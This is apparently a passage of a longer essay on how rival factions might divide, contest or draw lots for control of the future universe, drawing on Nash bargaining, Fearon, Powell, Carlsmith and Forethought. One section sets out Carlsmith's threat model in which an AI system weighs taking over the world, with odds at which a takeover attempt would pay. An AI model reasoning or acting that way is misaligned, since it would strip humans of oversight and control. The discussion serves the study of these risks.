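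A side can also improve its terms if it has something extra to offer. Tomasik imagines a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple makers wouldn't add any by default, but they can offer to in return for more than the third of the universe that matches their power. If a universe of filled staples contained half as many paperclips as a universe devoted to paperclips, Nash's rule would give the staple makers half of all resources. The paperclip makers would get the other half, plus the paperclips inside the staples. Together these are worth 0.75 to them, more than the 0.67 they expect from fighting.

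### Indivisible prizes and war

Nash assumes that the two sides can carry out whatever they agree. Political scientists who study war can't assume that, because no higher authority enforces agreements between states. Fearon first asks why states fight at all, since both sides would do better if they reached the same result without the losses of war. He imagines two people who can either agree how to divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

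Fearon's result assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, that neither side prefers an even gamble for everything to a certain half, and that the prize can be divided. The second condition fails for groups with convex values. Fearon thinks few leaders are like that, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. He compares such leaders to compulsive gamblers, who would take one risk after another until they had lost the state. This is a good reason to doubt that many governments have convex values, but it applies less well to a contest for the whole reachable universe, which might happen only once and would leave the winner with nothing more to gamble for.

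Fearon's example of an indivisible prize is the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Two candidates can't both be king, but he points out that governments could in principle pay each other, link the question to other issues, draw lots or let the candidates take turns. Nobody seems to have suggested taking turns, which would have violated too many conventions. Taking turns wouldn't help a group with all-or-nothing values anyway, because it divides time just as other deals divide territory. Drawing lots would still give such a group a chance of getting everything.

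Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisible goods aren't a separate explanation of war. War is a lottery in which one side wins the prize with probability p and the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. That side's expected value is p(1 − d) from war and p from drawing lots at the same odds. Both sides therefore prefer the draw, even if they can't divide the prize and even if they like risk. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.40 and the draw 0.50, as in the first table. For Powell, the question is then why states can't rely on each other to respect the result of the draw.

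The two sides might also disagree about their odds of winning a fight. In Fearon's example, if each person is certain of winning the $100, each demands at least $80, so no split is possible. Such disagreement can also rule out a lottery. If two all-or-nothing groups each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each values fighting at 0.56 and would need at least a 56% chance in a draw, but no draw can give both that much. If they are equally confident, a draw can satisfy both only when each puts its chance of winning a fight at 62.5% or less. Groups with square-root curves can tolerate more overconfidence, because they prefer half the universe to fighting unless they think their chance of winning is above 88%.

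Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information would agree on the odds of winning, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

### Why the loser would break the deal

Suppose the two evenly matched groups toss their coin. The agreement gives the loser nothing, but if the loser still has half the military power, it can start the contest it had agreed to avoid and expect 0.40. It therefore has good reason to break the agreement. The other group knows this, and neither will disarm because of a coin toss.

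Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute. Both parties may prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit, but arbitration achieves little if the loser can go to court anyway.

A division can be self-enforcing in a way that a lottery can't. A linear group with half the universe has 0.50 and would expect only 0.40 from a fight, so it keeps the agreement out of self-interest. The same is true of any division that both sides prefer to fighting, as long as the balance of power doesn't change. After an all-or-nothing lottery, the loser has less than it could expect from fighting, unless it has lost its power or cares about something else that a fight would endanger.

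Cross-value made no difference to the choice between dividing and fighting, but it matters a great deal to whether the loser respects the result. If the loser values the winner's universe at w, a new fight puts that value at risk. Suppose a new fight has a 20% chance of ruin. At even odds of winning, the loser will respect the result only if w is at least 0.67. The threshold falls to 0.29 if the loser has a 10% chance of winning, and to 0.04 if it has a 1% chance. If w is zero and the loser has nothing else to lose, fighting again is worthwhile for any chance of winning above zero.

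The winner could also offer the loser a tenth of the universe in return for its cooperation. This would be worth 0.32 to a loser with the square-root curve, 0.10 with the linear curve, 0.001 with the cubic curve, and nothing to a loser that needs 90%. The offer is therefore worth least to the groups that have the most reason to draw lots.

If both groups disarmed before the draw, a third party they both trusted would have to hold the power and hand it to the winner. Tomasik notes that contracts and legal enforcement help people keep deals in peaceful societies, but that keeping deals is much harder in a race to build advanced AI, where one faction might gain complete control. A winner that had promised its rival half the universe before the race would have no obvious reason to deliver it once nobody could oppose it.

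Distance makes enforcement harder still. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is 110 million light-years across, so a message from its edge takes about 55 million years to reach the centre. Inspectors could travel to distant galaxies as digital copies, but the locals might destroy them, and nobody else would know for millions of years. Tomasik thinks a balanced mix of factions in every galaxy might work better, because each could keep the others in check. Such a mix could protect a division, but it would defeat the purpose of a lottery, because a winner who needs 99% of everything can't leave half of each galaxy to its rivals.

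He therefore thinks factions could divide the universe most easily before they send out the first self-replicating probes. Even then, the agreement would last only if the settlers' descendants kept their original goals for billions of years, which he considers very hard to ensure.

Even linear groups can fail to keep a division if the balance of power changes. In one of Powell's models, two states bargain repeatedly over territory while one of them is about to become stronger. The rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its strength later, but once it is strong it can demand at least what it would expect to win by force. If its chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and both sides care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to attack now when

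Δ(1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys 20% of the territory's value, the other state can expect more from fighting now than from a later division when the rising state's chance of winning will increase by more than 25 percentage points. For instance, if that chance goes from 50% to 80%, the rising state can later insist on 64% of the territory (0.8 × 0.8). The other state then keeps 36%, less than the 40% it can expect from fighting now (0.5 × 0.8).

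*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies these arguments to states that compete over AI. The essay follows Fearon in treating indivisible prizes as a less convincing reason for war, partly because rivals can draw lots. It presents commitment problems as a much greater concern and argues that they contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### Fragility as a motive for seizing power

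Because each group could have a share equal to its chance of winning, a low cross-value didn't favour fighting. Peaceful options often give a group less than that. Carlsmith considers an AI system that can either try to take over the world or leave humans in charge. People usually use fragility to explain why we would dislike the universe such a system would create, but he points out that the system could have the same reason to dislike ours. If human values and the system's values are fragile with respect to each other, each side stands to lose nearly everything when the other prevails.

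Suppose a group or an AI system with linear values can either have 1% of the universe peacefully or enter a contest for all of it. If it enters the contest, there is a 20% chance of ruin, and if ruin is avoided, it has a 50% chance of winning. The peaceful option is worth 0.01 + 0.99w, and the contest is worth 0.4 + 0.4w.

| Cross-value w | Peaceful option | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
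| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Here the ranking depends on w, the value of the other side's future. Fighting for control is better than accepting a tiny share only if w is below about 0.66. Fragility can therefore give a group with linear values a motive to seize power when its peaceful share would be much smaller than its chance of winning.

Carlsmith argues that how much a system values a human future matters mainly when a takeover would be difficult. If a system could take over easily and almost certainly, by a method it had no objection to, it might do so to gain the last 1% of value, even if it thought a human future would be excellent. If a takeover is risky, the more the system values a human future, the better the odds it needs before trying. On a scale where a failed takeover is worth 0 and a successful one is worth 1, a system that values a human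 future at 0.9 needs better than a 90% chance of success, while one that values it at 0.01 may try with a 2% chance.

Other considerations could hold such a system back. It might object to the means it would have to use, or care about short-term goals such as finishing its assigned task. It might also need help from many other AI systems and have to share the gains with them. Carlsmith finds it somewhat strange to imagine AI systems reasoning in such philosophical terms, but he thinks we should expect sufficiently intelligent ones to recognise the fragility thesis if it is true. The same reasoning applies to people, since a political faction that expects nothing of value from its rivals' future has a similar motive to keep them out of power.

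### What sharing power can achieve

Carlsmith replies that people can make the peaceful option better. They could set up institutions and make credible commitments to share power, so that the other side can predict a future it finds at least acceptable. This narrows the gap between winning and not winning, even if neither side cares about the other's good for its own sake.

The smallest share worth as much to a rival as the contest depends on the rival's value curve and its chance of winning. The table shows this share when there is a 20% chance of ruin and the rival places no value on what anyone else builds.

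| Rival's value curve | 50% chance of winning | 5% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 16% | 0.16% |
| Linear | 40% | 4% |
| Cubic | 74% | 34% |
| Threshold at 90% | 90% | 90% |

Sharing power with a weak rival requires giving up little if the rival has concave values and a moderate amount if its values are linear. A weak rival with all-or-nothing values has no use for a small share. The others could offer it a 4% chance of everything, but then they would have to rely on the loser to accept the result, and they would have to give up the universe if they lost.

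A commenter on Carlsmith's essay offers an everyday example of power-sharing. An entirely selfish person has very different values from the rest of the world, which is billions of times more powerful and could easily take everything she has. But because of laws, moral norms and respect for others, it leaves her some freedom and a tiny fraction of its resources, enough to live well by her own standards. The commenter hopes that powerful AI systems would treat humans the same way. The example is encouraging for people whose wants are easy to satisfy, but we can learn little from it about rivals who want most of the universe.

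Spreading power widely may also help people fund shared moral goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Someone who cares more about private pleasures may not pay for these on their own, but might agree to contribute if everyone else does.

Suppose each person values a unit of resources at 1 if she spends it on herself, and at 0.1 if anyone spends it on a shared moral aim. If two people own everything equally, each gets 0.5 from spending her half on herself, but only 0.1 if they both spend their halves on the moral aim. If a hundred people own everything equally, each gets 0.01 from spending her share on herself, but 0.1 if they all spend their shares on the moral aim, so everyone would do ten times better by agreeing to do that. Forethought tentatively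 sees this kind of argument as a reason to distribute power relatively widely and to improve people's ability to coordinate.

But this works only if the promises are credible, and Carlsmith leaves open how best to make them credible. Powell's inequality gives a sense of how hard that is. If fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and both sides have linear values and care about the distant future, an agreement to share power would have to prevent either side from raising its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Otherwise, the side that expected to fall behind would do better to fight immediately.

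## What follows for someone who may be wrong about values

So far, each group has known what it values and wanted as much of it as possible. But some people want whatever is right to prevail, and admit that their rivals may be right. These people have less to fear from losing, since their rivals' victory might be the better outcome.

### A bet on being right

Suppose a woman thinks her own side's view has a 60% chance of being correct and the rival view has a 40% chance. Neither view values what the other would build, and we assume for now that the stakes are equal under both. A guaranteed victory for her side is worth 0.6 to her, because it has a 60% chance of producing the best future. The table shows her other options if both views have the same value curve.

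| Option | Linear | Square root | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain victory for her side | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal division | 0.50 | 0.71 | about 0 |
| Agreed coin toss for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even contest with a 20% chance of ruin | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Certain victory for the rival | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If both views are linear, doubt alone gives her no reason to share, because each galaxy does more expected good when it is used according to the view she finds more likely. If both views have square-root curves, she prefers even an equal division to guaranteed victory for her side, and the best split gives her side 69% of the universe. If both views are all-or-nothing, dividing the universe wastes the future whichever view is correct.

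In practice, nobody is likely to offer her a guaranteed victory. If a fight carried a 20% chance of ruin and her side was sure to win otherwise, it would be worth only 0.48 to her, less than the 0.5 that an equal division is worth on linear views. Someone with linear values and no doubts would choose that fight over half the universe, and would do so whenever her chance of winning, if ruin was avoided, was above 62.5%.

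An even contest is also worth no more to her than letting the rival win, so she should concede if her side's chance of winning is below one half. This is because her doubt works like a cross-value of two thirds. She values the rival's universe at 0.4 and her own side's at 0.6. Two thirds is also the cross-value at which the loser of an agreed lottery has no reason to break the agreement if a new fight would have even odds. So all-or-nothing groups may be able to rely on a lottery if both seriously doubt their own values and each believes the other does too.

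The contest would be worth more if the correct view tended to win. If the correct view won four times out of five, whichever view it was, the contest would be worth 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), more than a certain victory for her own side. But MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a footnote to MacAskill's series that they see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win by force.

### Choosing from behind a veil

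Another way to be impartial is to set aside the question of who is right and choose as if you didn't know which side you were on. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. According to *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi assumed that the chooser had an equal chance of being any person in society and concluded that a rational chooser would maximise average utility. John Rawls later popularised the veil but used it to argue that we should choose the arrangement that is best for whoever does worst.

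The next table shows the results of both rules for two groups of equal size with cubic value curves. Rawls's rule gives different results depending on whether we apply it to the sides' prospects before a draw or fight, or to what they have afterwards.

| Arrangement | Average (Harsanyi) | Worse-off side beforehand (Rawls) | Worse-off side afterwards (Rawls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
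| Coin toss for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One side named as the winner | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Even contest with a 20% chance of ruin | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Harsanyi's version ranks a lottery or a single winner above a split, and by a wider margin if values are strictly all-or-nothing, because a split is then worth nothing. Under Rawls's rule, the coin toss is better if we judge prospects, but the split is better if we judge results, since it gives each side an eighth of the possible value, while the toss leaves the loser with nothing.

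Harsanyi's average also treats tossing a coin the same as naming a winner. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer must either count fairness as part of an outcome's value or reject the independence condition.

His version is harsher when the groups differ in size. Suppose that 70% of people belong to one group and 30% to the other, and each person's utility is the value of the future by their group's standards. If value is linear in a group's share of the universe, average utility is 0.70 when the majority gets everything and only 0.58 when the groups divide the universe in proportion to their numbers. If value grows with the square root of the share, average utility is highest when the minority gets about 16%. So the equal chance of being anyone protects a minority only if the majority loses little by sharing.

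Forethought observes in a footnote that none of us knows what we would want after long reflection, so to some extent people today really are behind a veil of ignorance. They might therefore agree now to follow some widely endorsed process of reflection, though they would be less willing once they knew what it would lead them to want.

This veil is thin, because people can guess which way they would lean and already know how much power they have. It also doesn't stop anyone from regretting the agreement later. Two all-or-nothing groups might readily agree to a lottery before either knew who would benefit, but the loser would still have to respect the result.

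### How much is at stake on each view

The figures change if more is at stake under one view than the other. Suppose the best future matters twice as much if the rival's view is correct. To the woman with doubts, a victory for the rival is then worth 0.8 (0.4 × 2), and a victory for her own side is worth 0.6. If both views are linear, she should want the rival to get everything, even though she thinks the rival's view is probably wrong.

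She can't use the gambles that define each view's scale to work out whether the stakes differ, because the gambles leave each scale's zero and unit open. One view's unit could be worth any number of the other's. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this matters with three utilitarian views, each given a credence of one third. One has no limits on value, one has only an upper limit, and one has both upper and lower limits.

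| Future | No limits | Upper limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

They then compare two plans. The safety-focused plan gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused plan gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

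To combine the views, we have to assume that some difference in value is the same size under each of them. The next table uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Extinction is worth 0 in every row, but the units differ between rows, so we can only compare figures within a row.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
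|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst and the best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to share | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the view with only an upper limit dominates because dystopia is worth −10,000 on that view, so even a 10% chance of it outweighs everything else. In the second and third rows, that loss shrinks to about one unit, and the upside-focused option is better.

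Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods because they depend on the size of the universe we can affect. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that it was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. These methods would have required someone facing the same options as before to cut the weight of the unlimited view to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

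The last row compares the views in pairs. On both the unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit, each additional bad counts as much as the last, so it seems natural to treat the worst future as equally bad on both, at −10,000. On the unlimited view, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so it is worth 10,000. The upper limit seems to be the same on the two limited views, and it stays at 1. Far more is now at stake on the unlimited view than on the others, and the unlimited view favours the upside-focused option.

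Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider variance normalisation, which roughly gives every view the same typical spread of value across possible futures. By their calculation, the safety-focused option then comes out slightly ahead of the other. They consider this and the pairwise method the most plausible. Under both methods, the gap in value between extinction and the best future is larger for the unlimited view than for the limited ones, so the unlimited view should usually have the most influence over choices between options that are all better than extinction.

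Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one reply: on unlimited views, the worlds that matter most would be those where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. If each view has a fixed amount of influence to spread over all possible worlds, unlimited views should have little influence in this one. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusions, and there is good reason for caution because their two preferred methods give conflicting results about the two options.

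The Milky Way deal looks good under nearly every method. For someone who thinks the linear view and the easily satisfied view are equally likely, the deal is worthwhile unless more than 20 billion times as much is at stake on the linear view. No such bargain exists between two linear views, so the comparison of stakes can decide which one should get everything.

### Whether to seek power

Forethought rejects, for most people, the idea that you should gain as much power as you can because good futures are a narrow target and other people will never come to share your values. It considers three possible outcomes of moral reflection: almost no one converges, humans converge only with each other, or a large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems converge. It sets aside the second as less likely and compares the other two.

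First, suppose that almost no one converges and you hold a billionth of the world's power. By your standards, the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. That fraction is larger than your share of power because you might influence a major decision or gain from moral trade. Even if you spent your life seeking power and increased your share a hundredfold, the fraction would rise only to a millionth.

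Now suppose there is broad convergence, an 80% chance of survival, and a future worth 0.1 if humanity survives. You could gain the same millionth by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 (0.00001 × 0.1), or by raising the value of that future by slightly more than one part in a million. Forethought thinks someone who devotes their life to either aim can do better than this.

That judgement is the weakest step. If such contributions added up, 20,000 people who each raised the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would eliminate the 20% risk. One part in 100,000 therefore seems optimistic for an average contributor, though the first people to work on a neglected problem may achieve much more than later ones.

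To compare the two futures, you also need a view about the stakes, because you are judging one by your own unusual values and the other by values that many beings share. Forethought's second reason for acting on the assumption of broad convergence is that you may care more about what happens if that assumption is true. Forethought calls this reason much more debatable than the first. MacAskill says he does care more about what happens in that case.

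The choice also depends on how likely each case is. Suppose trying to improve the world achieves ten times as much under broad convergence as seeking power does when almost no one converges, and each strategy achieves nothing in the other case. An ordinary person should then seek power only if the chance that almost no one converges is above 91%.

The argument is much weaker for someone who is already powerful. According to a footnote in the essay, it "sadly" works only if you are not already extremely powerful. For example, a ruler with linear values who could raise her share of global power from 10% to 30% would gain 0.2 by doing so if almost no one converges. Under broad convergence, she might instead use her existing power to raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90% and the value of a surviving future from 0.10 to 0.15, for a combined gain of 0.055. Seeking power is then better once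 the chance that almost no one converges exceeds about 22%. If the attempt has a 20% chance of ruining everything, the threshold rises to about 34%.

These figures are invented, but they show that the people with the best chance of seizing power have the least reason to be persuaded by the one-in-a-billion calculation. The case against their seizing power has to rest on other grounds, such as the danger of the struggle, the wrongness of the means and the chance that their values are mistaken.

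Broad convergence might seem to make a seizure of power less harmful. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts thought a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about. Suppose that 30% of people would do so and the rest would produce nothing of value. Choosing one ruler at random would then give a 30% chance that the whole universe is used well, while giving everyone an equal share would mean that 30% of it is.

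| Correct view's value curve | One ruler chosen at random | Equal shares for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Square root | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.30 | about 0 |

So an all-or-nothing view would favour the single ruler even here. But the people who seize power are not a random sample, and they may be less willing than others to change their minds. Equal shares also allow trade, which could raise the figures in the last column.

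Trade requires that someone with the correct view has resources to trade, so Forethought lists concentrated power as a major obstacle. If only one person in a million would come to hold the correct view and act on it, a randomly chosen ruling group of 1,000 people would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a group of ten million would almost certainly include at least one.

### Keeping options open

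A person with doubts can also try to postpone the decision until people know more. With the earlier credences of 60% and 40% and two linear views, giving everything to the likelier view now is worth 0.6. If further thought would identify the correct view 80% of the time, waiting and then acting on the result would be worth 0.8, so waiting is better if the chance of ruin in the meantime is below 25%. On square-root curves, a good division is already worth 0.72 and waiting raises this to only 0.83, so waiting is better only if the chance of ruin is below 13%.

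Waiting also allows for the possibility that both sides are wrong. If the woman gave half her credence to views that neither side holds, every option in the first table would lose half its value, and their ranking would stay the same. Only an option that let people discover and adopt another view could recover some of the lost value.

MacAskill hopes society can reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which people can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what it looks like. He thinks that in viatopia, existential risk would plausibly be very low, many moral viewpoints could flourish, and people would make decisions carefully and reflectively. He also thinks time may be short, because he expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI.

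*How to Make the Future Better* suggests several ways to keep options open. Countries could delay large-scale claims on resources in space, perhaps through rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws and institutions could expire unless people renew them, as Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to do after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. MacAskill notes that making the first agreements interim helped bring in countries other than the United States.

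Temporary agreements can conflict with the credible promises that make sharing attractive. If one side expects to be much weaker when an agreement expires, it has a reason to fight now or demand permanent terms. An agreement could reduce this problem by leaving open how people will use the galaxies while guaranteeing that no side loses its vote.

MacAskill also argues that rival countries could agree to slow the development of AI and share its benefits, because having 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. That comparison holds for concave values, which probably describe most of what nations want today. With linear values the two are equally good. If value rises with the cube of the share, 80% of the pie is worth only about 51% as much as the whole, so the 80% chance of getting all of it is better.

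How people use the extra time also matters. Forethought distinguishes procedures that give people what they want from procedures that combine their best guesses about what is right. Suppose 101 people choose between two linear views, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct one. If each person uses an equal share of the resources as they think best, an expected 60% of the resources goes to the correct view. If they all follow a majority vote, they choose correctly about 98% of the time. But people who grew up with the same ideas tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the vote less reliable. If their mistakes were perfectly correlated, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

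### Aiming at a target you will probably miss

Whether it is wise to aim for the best futures is still an open question. When Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited members of the Effective Altruism Forum to send Moorhouse questions about the series, one reader accepted that near-best futures are rare but asked why anyone should aim for them. The series compares reaching such a future to sailing to a small island. The reader preferred to picture society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and thought the crew should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters. He argued that neither approach is likely to reach the island, but that steady improvement makes life better along the way.

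According to the series, humanity will probably fall far short of what the future could be. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of its potential. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%.

Moorhouse agreed that the comparison with an island can mislead. Life on the ship matters whether or not the ship arrives, futures don't divide neatly into success and failure, and the value of the voyage may depend on the route. He then separated two worries. The first is that the plan most likely to produce a great future may be worse on average than other plans, for example if it means concentrating power and hoping that the ruler chooses well. He found this fairly plausible, but he didn't think anyone was obliged to follow such a plan. Asking whether an action makes great futures more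 likely is only a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value.

The rule can fail. Suppose the future has a 5% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0.05, so its expected value is 0.0975. A bold plan raises the chance of the best future to 8% but lowers the value of all other outcomes to 0.02. The expected value is then 0.0984, almost the same as before. A modest plan keeps the 5% chance and doubles the value of the other outcomes to 0.10, which raises the expected value to 0.145.

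The other worry is that the plan with the highest expected value may be a long shot that usually ends badly. Moorhouse was sympathetic to this too. He replied that the series doesn't claim the right action is always the one with the highest expected value. He also hoped the two approaches would recommend similar things in practice, since concentrated power looks bad under both.

The reader answered with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's idea that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best possible society. A permanent treaty dividing the galaxies could be an example. It might greatly reduce the risk of war in this century but prevent later generations from making a much better division once they understood more about what they wanted.

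The value curve also affects how much steady improvement can achieve. A common-sense utopia could be enough on an easily satisfied view, but on a linear view it helps only if it also affects how people later use the other galaxies. Someone unsure which view is right has reason to prefer improvements that are good on both, such as institutions that make life better now and can still correct their mistakes when people begin to settle other stars.
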